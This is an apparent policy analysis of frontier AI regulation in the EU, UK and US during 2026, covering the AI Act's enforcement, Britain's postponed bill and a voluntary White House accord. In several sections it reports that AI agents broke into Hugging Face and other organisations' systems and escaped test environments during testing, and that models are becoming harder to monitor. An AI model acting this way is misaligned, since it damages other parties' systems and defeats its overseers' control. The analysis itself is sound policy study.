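*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Some of the code's duties, such as watching for misuse after release, are hard to carry out on open models like Meta's Llama. That may have contributed to Meta's decision not to sign, though Mistral also publishes model weights and signed the whole code.

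xAI's choice is more surprising. The company accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk and objected to the rest, particularly the copyright rules. Safety testing costs a developer some staff and time, but copyright claims could affect the data on which its whole business depends. For at least one holdout, then, the safety rules were not the sticking point.

The refusals did little damage because so many rivals had signed. Meta could not credibly argue that compliance was impossible when OpenAI, Google and a much smaller French company had all promised to comply. But unlike a statute, the code is not binding. Chatham House calls it "highly contested" and warns that its non-binding status leaves it vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. A signatory could withdraw, and the Commission would then have to prove a breach of the Act itself, which is worded much more vaguely than the code.

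### What the Omnibus postponed

In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover the rules for models, due in August 2025, and those for high-risk uses, due a year later. The European branch of CCIA, the trade group that later campaigned in Washington for pre-emption, had also called for a delay. The Commission publicly refused, and the rules for models took effect on schedule. Mistral signed the code soon after signing the letter.

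Four months later, in November 2025, the Commission gave way on the other half of the request and proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It said that consultations during the year had revealed "implementation challenges". The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the rules for high-risk uses would have started. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the new dates.

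| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and education | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
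| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI-made sexual images without consent and child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

The law's preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and to delays in setting up national authorities. These were real problems, since a manufacturer can't easily certify a product against an unfinished standard. But they applied much less to frontier models, because the code of practice already existed. The postponement most helped companies that use AI in lending, recruitment or machinery, and many of these companies are European.

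Paech (2026) criticises the delay for permanently exempting more high-risk systems. Systems that companies put on the market before the new dates stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. The Legal 500 warns companies not to count on another extension, because legislators chose fixed dates instead of tying them to when standards become available.

The Omnibus gave frontier developers no relief, and in some ways it tightened control over them. With some exceptions, it gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sole authority over systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model. The office can now carry out inspections and impose penalties that grow until a company complies.

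The new bans show that legislators can add a rule quickly when the harm is visible. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X under a different law after its Grok tool produced sexual images of real people. By December the Act banned systems that make such images without consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban can cover a general-purpose image tool if it could foreseeably produce such images and its provider lacks adequate safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the limit for ignoring a catastrophic risk.

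Timing is one likely reason the campaign for delay succeeded against one part of the Act and failed against the other. The model rules were already in force when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and most large developers had promised to follow them. Undoing them would have meant releasing companies from duties they had said they could meet. Legislators also settled the Omnibus in May 2026, a month after Anthropic's Mythos had drawn attention to what frontier models could do. That attention probably made it harder to argue that such models needed less supervision, though nobody has shown that Mythos changed any votes.

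### Products that reached Europe late

Altman's threat to leave came to nothing, but companies have often withheld particular products from Europe. The best-documented cases date from 2023 to 2025.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Main law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Data protection |
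| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Around April 1, 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excludes people and companies based in the EU | Data protection |

The delays in releasing AI products in the European Union range from four months to a year and a half. Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises most large American technology companies, held up Google's Bard and questioned Meta's use of Europeans' posts as training data. Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires it to open parts of the iPhone to rivals. European Mac users could get Apple Intelligence in October 2024, and the law's rules for Apple's operating systems did not cover the Mac. This supports Apple's explanation but doesn't show that a delay was the only way to comply.

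The AI Act's duties for models can't have directly caused any of these delays, because the duties began only in August 2025. Companies might have held products back in anticipation, and Meta did complain in 2024 about Europe's unpredictable regulation in general. But the Act also gave companies a reason to launch early. According to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers who placed a model on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply, which gives them two extra years.

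The period since then is harder to judge. In September 2026 the Commission declined to answer reporters' questions about particular model versions and their availability in the EU, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The most severe loss of access that year came from the American export directive of June 2026, not from European law. The directive cut off non-US citizens, including Europeans, from Mythos and Fable.

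The record supports the earlier prediction that partial exit would be more common than full withdrawal. The AI Act appears to have been a minor cause of these partial exits so far. Europeans waited 18 months for Meta's assistant because of the data protection law, which has been in force since 2018 without driving out any of the large technology companies.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over model developers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. In extreme cases, it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market, or recall it. No American state agency has comparable powers over frontier models.

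The office first used its powers that month, by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. The earlier date is more reliable because Mätzler represents model developers and dealt with the requests directly. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data. A company that gives a false or misleading answer can be fined.

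In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed that the recipients of the questions included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report.

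Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission later asked for more information: how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of models that escape a testing environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", so a developer could argue that a model still under test is outside the law, even if it attacks someone. That argument is much weaker for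 a model the developer already sells in Europe.

A break-in may go unreported under California's SB 53 because nobody was hurt, and under the EU's AI Act because the model had not yet gone on sale. Market-access rules are good at reaching foreign companies, but they have the least control over a model before it goes on sale, when some of the most dangerous tests take place.

The AI Office is also small for its task. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and the Commission is building secure facilities where it can test models itself. Until those are ready, it has to rely heavily on what developers report. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, researchers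 and two members of the European Parliament ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing use and test results.

The signatories also want the Commission to move from questions to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. It had done none of these when they wrote in November. Three months is too short to call that a failure, since the Commission needs evidence that would survive a challenge in court. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that pressed for early action, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The six months end in about February 2027.

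### Has the Brussels effect reached AI?

In August 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that some parts of the AI Act, though not all, would likely spread beyond Europe in two ways. Companies would offer EU-compliant products in other countries because separate versions would cost too much (a de facto effect), and other governments would copy the rules (a de jure effect).

Their most confident prediction was about high-risk products such as medical devices and software for managing workers. Nobody can test it yet, because the Omnibus postponed those rules until 2027 and 2028. They were more cautious about general-purpose models, writing that these "may also" experience a de facto effect.

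The evidence for those models is mixed. A developer normally trains one model for the whole world, so a safety test it runs for the AI Office also benefits users outside the EU. The Future of Life Institute found that developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which fits the prediction. But most of them had begun publishing frameworks in 2023 and 2024, before the EU's duties applied. California's deadline also came only five months after Europe's, so developers would probably have behaved much the same if they were responding to California's law.

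Other duties are easy to confine to Europe. A company can send the AI Office a document that nobody else sees, or leave a feature out of its European app. The delayed products in the table are examples of this separate treatment, which weakens a Brussels effect.

Under both the code of practice and the American state laws, developers are expected to write a safety framework, assess each new model and report serious incidents. The code's deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some injuries, while California generally allows 15 days. The code also includes outside evaluation in many cases, a requirement that California and New York dropped. A developer can use much of the same compliance material for both, and OpenAI relied on this overlap when it asked Newsom to accept its signature of the code in place of state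 requirements.

The overlap doesn't prove that the states copied the EU. Their compute threshold came from President Biden's executive order, not from the AI Act, and both the state laws and the code drew on what the companies already did. SB 1047 had little in common with the AI Act beyond a compute threshold and a concern about large models, though Lee-Makiyama and Lozano think the Act inspired Californian legislators, or at least put peer pressure on them. The EU's most likely influence was indirect, in that developers who had promised it a safety framework found it harder to tell Californian legislators that one was unworkable.

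Siegmann and Anderljung thought China more likely than the United States to copy the Act. They also suggested that Californian rules might influence federal law. The FRONTIER Act in Congress supports that suggestion because it borrows heavily from the state laws, though it has not passed.

They were too optimistic about one condition, the EU's capacity to regulate, which they rated as high because of its record of writing detailed rules. Supervising frontier models also takes people who can test them, and the AI Office has few. Lawmakers elsewhere have less reason to copy a law before they see it work.

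The prediction also gave little weight to pressure from Washington. The factors it examined concern markets, costs and regulators, and none covers the possibility of a foreign government punishing the regulator. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Chatham House names fear of an American backlash as one reason for the EU's shift from safety towards competitiveness, alongside industry pressure and worries about growth.

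This pressure has not stopped enforcement altogether. The Commission still fined Google, and in September the company changed its search results to stop favouring its own services, according to etailment. The AI Office sent its first requests for information a month after Trump's warning. But such requests carry little risk for the EU, and a large fine on OpenAI, or an order to withdraw one of its models, would be a much harder test of its willingness to enforce the rules.

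The American government has also resisted the EU's efforts to spread its approach by treaty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American opposition. After the Democrats won Congress in November, the EU renewed the attempt, hoping that a weakened president would be easier to persuade. Congress can't make him sign an agreement, so the election helps less than EU officials may expect.

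The EU has bound foreign AI developers inside its own market, which required only that the market be too valuable to leave. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now answer to an EU regulator, although none of them is based in the EU. Other countries have so far mostly not adopted the EU's rules. Chatham House concludes that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI", because countries that might have copied the EU have turned to lighter rules or to deals with the United States and China. That is a fair description of other governments, but it understates the effect on companies.

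## The United Kingdom's promised AI bill

The United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020, so the AI Act doesn't apply there, and Britain has no law of its own for frontier developers. The Labour Party promised one in 2024 and won that July's general election with a large majority. By early December 2026, the government hadn't introduced a bill. It had the votes to pass one, and there is little sign that developers openly campaigned against the idea, so the delay is a good test of how much a public commitment achieves by itself.

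### How the promise weakened

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman before the election, made the most specific promises. In February 2024 he said a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share their test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Transformer reports that he also promised to put the government's AI Safety Institute on "a statutory footing" and make frontier developers release their safety data.

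Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted by Computer Weekly. It set no date and didn't say what the companies would have to do.

The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for the next session of Parliament, was even vaguer than the plan for compulsory data sharing set out about five months earlier. In July 2024 the King said that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. Leonard's *King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'* points out that the speech announced no specific AI bill.

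### The postponements and the reasons for them

| Date | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | A draft bill | The government published nothing |
| June 2025 | A narrow bill on testing the most powerful models | Kyle planned a wider bill for the next session instead |
| Autumn 2025 | A public consultation | It had not begun by March 2026 |
| June 2026 | A frontier bill in the new session | Ministers promoted a bill to help companies try out AI products |
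| September 2026 | A response to the summer's AI break-ins | The government announced cyber security measures and no frontier bill |

The delay in June 2025 was the most damaging, because by then the government had a narrow proposal. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian news report, describes a bill that would have required companies to submit their models to the institute for testing. According to the report, the government postponed the bill to align with the Trump administration and to avoid discouraging investment in AI. The report doesn't attribute either motive to a minister, so neither is an official explanation.

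The government's wish for a wider bill, one that also covered copyright, is better documented, since Kyle declared it as his plan. Musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney were then fighting a proposal to let AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. The House of Lords had voted to make the companies declare whether they used such work.

It is reasonable to infer that the copyright dispute then held up the safety rules. A narrow bill would have affected a few developers, while a bill on copyright also mattered to publishers, songwriters and start-ups, who could each object to a different part. The Illinois sponsor did the opposite when she switched to the narrower SB 315.

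Ministers gave a more general explanation. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in a written answer in February 2026 that existing regulators should supervise most AI systems at the point of use (*Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan, 2026). That is an argument against a broad law like the EU's, but it doesn't explain why the government hasn't regulated the handful of developers whose models are the obvious candidates for an exception. According to Computer Weekly, the government had indicated that frontier AI would need an act of Parliament.

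*AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), published on the Labour-supporting site LabourList, gave a simpler reason, "competing priorities". This is plausible for any new government but hard to check.

The best public evidence for the investment motive comes from Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor. In January 2026 she said that Britain didn't "stymie business with unnecessary red tape", and that four new zones for AI data centres would generate £100 billion of investment (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*). But she was talking about regulation in general, not the missing bill. In June she said the government would legislate for an "AI Growth Lab", where companies could test products (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*).

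Britain's holding back from legislation did not secure OpenAI's investment. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI pulled out of a planned British data centre, citing regulation and high energy costs, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Narayan disputed that either was prohibitive. OpenAI can't have meant a frontier safety law already in force, because Britain had none. The company kept its British customers after dropping the project.

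The Washington motive is the hardest to confirm. The American export directive on Anthropic's models gave ministers a stronger reason for caution, but it came in June 2026, a year after Kyle postponed the bill, so it can't explain the postponement. If the reported motives are right, Lindblom's account of structural power fits the British case well, because officials gave up a rule in order to protect investment, and no developer had to make a public threat.

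### Testing by agreement

Instead of a law, Britain has the AI Security Institute, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It employs more than a hundred technical experts and tests frontier models, often before release, with the developers' consent. A minister told the House of Lords that it was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In February 2026 another minister said that it had run more than 30 tests in a couple of months against "clear red lines", such as self-replication and deception (Westminster Brief).

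The institute has far more technical staff than the evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office, but it lacks that office's legal powers and can only ask companies to cooperate. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in a November 2026 report, *Guardrails for growth*, that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

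Suppose the institute finds that an unreleased model gives useful help with a biological weapon, but the developer thinks its safeguards are adequate. The institute can warn the company and ministers, but the company can still release the model. Other regulators can't stop the release either. At least 13 have some responsibility for AI, but the communications, privacy and equality regulators told Parliament they can't refuse a new AI product or require approval in advance, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026).

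Access can also lapse. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported in October 2026 that the institute had "once again" received access to major American models before release, which implies an interruption. The export directive may have caused it, but that is a guess.

For most of the past two years, this arrangement probably weakened the case for a law because ministers could cite it as action on AI safety. When an MP asked in May 2026 how the government was ensuring responsible AI development, Narayan named the institute first (Westminster Brief). A voluntary system that works also makes a compulsory one look unnecessary, and ministers may fear that developers would share less with a body that could punish them.

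Yet the AI Security Institute also makes a future law easier to enforce. The narrow bill of 2025 would mainly have made the institute's existing tests compulsory. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister recalled that Britain created its first factory inspectors in 1833 because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. His comparison supports building expertise early, but the institute, unlike the factory inspectors, has no laws to enforce.

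Relying on goodwill also makes personal connections more important. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford's appointment came after the main postponements, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic caused them.

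### New pressure since September 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on July 20, 2026, and gave Narayan a seat in Cabinet meetings. The following month, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the policy researcher Oliver Ritchie urged Burnham to keep the manifesto promise. He argued that in 2024 the case for it had rested heavily on hypothetical capabilities, and that those capabilities now existed.

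In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on September 7 about incidents that summer in which AI agents broke out of test environments, including one at the AI Security Institute. He listed £115 million for biosecurity and incident response, new security guidance, and a cyber security bill already before Parliament. He wrote that existing best practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. His claim could equally support making best practice compulsory, but he announced no bill on frontier AI.

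A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both chambers, called for an AI bill and a single regulator. The bill would cover every sector, with stricter duties for riskier systems and bans on some uses (Mondaq, *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, 2026). The privacy regulator had told the committee that current law could handle AI's challenges to privacy. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) add in *AI & Human Rights* that a single regulator might lack specialist knowledge and that the act would take time to draft. The committee's bill would be much wider than the one promised in the manifesto, and it could face the same problems as Kyle's.

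Narayan's replies committed him to very little. On September 23 he wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In his October speech he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the accompanying plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She said even the incident reports under discussion might come only from victims, such as a hospital whose computers an AI system had attacked.

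Byrne's committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, then identified ten gaps in British AI safety rules. The missing measures include independent checks on safety claims, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and a power to stop a release. California already requires incident reports and protects some whistleblowers, so Britain lacks even some of the milder American rules.

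Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke out about AI on November 30, after a cyberattack on the department that pays state benefits. He believed AI tools had enabled the attack. The AI Security Institute had written to warn him that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the exchange in which he told MPs that AI needed human control, openness from developers, independent verification and a focus on public benefit. He said the leading developers had told him they were worried too, and that some in the industry thought intervention was needed.

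These principles would fit easily into a bill, but Burnham plans to pursue them through an international agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposes a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Meanwhile, Burnham has "asked" companies to be transparent. The announcement includes a promise to pass the cyber security bill, but no bill for frontier developers.

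The international route has some merit, because Britain can't control models that companies build and release abroad. It also suits the companies. Executives from Meta and Microsoft had told Parliament in February that they would welcome more consistent global standards, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. But an agreement among governments usually binds companies only through national laws, so Britain would probably still have to pass a bill.

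### What the promise lacked

Neither the manifesto nor the King's Speech set a deadline, so ministers could let each expected date pass without breaking a formal commitment. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* gives the clearest date now, the Manchester summit on November 27–28, 2027, but that is a target for an international agreement, not a British law.

The government also had not appointed a group to decide what the bill should say. The AI Security Institute studies risks and tests models. Kyle did promise a cross-party parliamentary group, but on AI and copyright. When the cyberattack drew Burnham's attention to AI in November, he had no published government draft to adopt. The parliamentary committees had by then done some of the work of developing the bill's content, but ministers hadn't asked for it and didn't have to follow it.

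Most importantly, Britain lacked a legislator who could force a decision. Newsom's promise in California had no deadline either, but Wiener could send him another bill. In Britain, the government controls most of the Commons timetable, and a bill from an individual MP rarely passes without its support. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced one in September to ban superintelligent AI. The government refused to back it, saying it wasn't the "right approach", but left room for narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

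Supporters of regulation kept quoting the manifesto, which is the tactic rhetorical entrapment relies on. But ministers never had to vote against the promised bill or veto it, because they could say they were still considering the matter. Saying so caused them only some embarrassment.

Market size was probably a smaller obstacle. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) observes that Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets, and Byrne's committee notes that most leading developers are headquartered outside British jurisdiction. A market-access rule could still reach them when they sell in Britain, which has far more people than California. If the rule resembled SB 53, they could reuse documents they already write for other governments, so few would have reason to leave the British market. They could much more easily cancel a data centre, and the reported reasons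 for the delay suggest that ministers worried more about losing investment than about losing access to the models.

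## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the White House accord

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to a Reuters report cited in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nobody was hurt, but supporters of regulation could now cite real incidents as well as hypothetical harms. That should have made status quo framing more effective, because people could see what AI agents did without binding federal rules.

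By early December Congress had not passed a frontier safety law. The main federal response was a voluntary accord that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29.

### Why the Senate did not act

In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. A narrower bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would have required developers to build an emergency shutdown switch into advanced models. The companies would have controlled the switch, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act of July would have let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

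Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that lets the Senate skip its usual steps if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, and that Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026) reports that two weeks later a Republican objection blocked a safety bill by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Since one senator can stop a bill this way, neither defeat shows how the full Senate would have voted.

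Kennedy had chosen the shortcut because he thought a broader law "would be impossible" before the November elections, and probably in the weeks after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). The Senate's main bipartisan talks, between Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had also stalled by September 29. Cruz told Everett and Gold that he and Klobuchar had not agreed on a bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the elections (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

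Congress had a recognised problem, ready proposals and arguably the favourable mood that Kingdon's theory also requires, but its members disagreed about which proposal to adopt. Some wanted a shutdown switch, others wanted liability, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act wanted audits and disclosure in exchange for overriding state laws. The election also left little time to settle these differences. These ordinary obstacles helped companies that opposed a federal law, regardless of what their lobbying achieved.

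Authorities that already had legal powers moved faster. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions within weeks of the break-in because its powers over model developers had just taken effect. In Washington, the incidents led lawmakers to prepare for future ones. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. It plans to help write bills and to assess why AI systems malfunction when they do, so that it can advise Congress on how to respond. If Birkland is right that focusing events need organised groups to use them, the caucus could make a future incident more likely to produce a law.

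### Companies ask for rules

On September 9 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. A letter from employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, had almost the same title as Amodei's essay.

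The incidents can't fully explain OpenAI's position, because it had already endorsed the Illinois audit law in May and published a blueprint for a federal framework by June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the blueprint for listing obligations without stating what must be in place before anyone can meet them. For example, audits and tests for severe risks depend on earlier steps that the blueprint leaves out. A company can therefore sincerely support these duties and still not have to meet any of them for years.

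OpenAI has also changed its position before. Altman asked Congress for AI regulation in 2023 but told lawmakers in May 2025 that none was needed, according to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025). In 2023 he also warned that OpenAI might leave Europe over the AI Act. A company's general request for regulation therefore does not reliably predict how it will treat a specific bill or what it will want two years later.

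The companies also have a commercial reason to want a binding rule on pace, since a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Competitors that agree privately to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A statute could let the companies coordinate legally.

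At a Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley rejected an antitrust exemption, further cooperation between the companies, and any role for them in writing the rules. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes the bill he proposed instead. The bill would make companies liable for harm if they designed their agents recklessly, and users liable if they deployed them recklessly. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards.

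Amodei and Hawley both presented inaction as dangerous, but Amodei described a shared problem that companies and governments should manage together. Hawley treated an AI agent as a faulty product whose maker should pay for the damage, and complained that executives talked about "the end of the world" while avoiding blame. Voters probably find his version easier to follow because it has a clear culprit. It would also make AI companies liable for harm, a provision that California dropped from the second of its two bills and that OpenAI tried to limit in Illinois.

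The summer's incidents could matter under Hawley's proposed standard even though nobody was hurt. In 2025, a developer whose agent broke into a company might have argued that it couldn't have foreseen the break-in, but that argument is much harder to make after July 2026.

### When regulation is the danger

Opponents used the same technique to present regulation as the threat. Paul warned that an open-ended shutdown requirement could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a shutdown switch into tools that analyse prescriptions. His objection to broad drafting was reasonable, but a compute threshold like California's would largely resolve it, since most medical software uses far less computing than a frontier model.

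MeriTalk reports that many Republicans instead emphasised competition with China. On this view, a safety rule puts America's lead at risk. The argument is harder to test than Paul's because it depends on how much a given rule would slow American companies and on what Chinese developers would do. A duty to report incidents would presumably slow American companies very little, while a long mandatory pause could slow them a great deal.

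On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications where the law allows. The change was meant to convey the technology's promise. Crowell & Moring cites a poll in which 53 per cent preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent preferred "super intelligence".

None of this shows whether status quo framing changes minds. Brookings cites a 2025 survey in which 72 per cent of American adults had concerns about AI, and in the 2026 exit poll two-thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good. The two surveys used different questions and sampled different groups, so comparing them can't measure a change in opinion, and neither tested different descriptions of a rule.

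A proper test would randomly divide respondents into two groups. One would read that developers currently have no federal duty to report dangerous incidents, and the other would read that Congress may create such a duty. Both would then say whether they supported the same bill. With 1,000 people in each group and support near 50 per cent, the difference would need to exceed about 4.4 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Even a larger difference might disappear once respondents heard the argument about China.

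### What the six companies signed

The five largest AI developers (Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) and their main chip supplier, Nvidia, signed the one-page accord. Greg Brockman, who had helped fund the campaign against Alex Bores, signed for OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times.

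The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four undertakings:

- Internal controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems.
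- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company acts on them.

The clause on hacking closely matches what happened that summer. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which could add to their antitrust problems. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Blumenthal replied that a company could choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

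The companies met administration officials on December 3 and set dates for some of these steps. The table compares the accord with Illinois's audit law, using the White House's account of that meeting in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Six signatories | All large frontier developers |
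| Outside auditor | Companies hire one by December 31, 2026 | Yearly audits from January 1, 2028 |
| What the auditor checks | Whether controls work as intended | Whether the developer substantially complied with its framework and the act |
| Who receives the findings | A committee of the company's board | State authorities and the public, with redactions |
| Incident reports to government | Not among the four undertakings | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger |
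| Penalties | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The accord sets a faster schedule than Illinois's law. In May, NetChoice argued that developers could not meet the law's audit timetable because the AI auditing profession barely existed. In December, six companies, including Google and Meta, agreed to hire an auditor within four weeks. Hiring an auditor is much easier than completing a credible audit, but the promise still weakens the claim that outside audits are premature.

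The other commitments from the December meeting are less firm. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027. By the end of December they will announce a process for putting the internal controls in place, three months after they promised the controls. Their minimum standards for those controls are due on January 31, a month after they hire the auditors, so the auditors may start work before there is an agreed standard to apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the accord has no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor.

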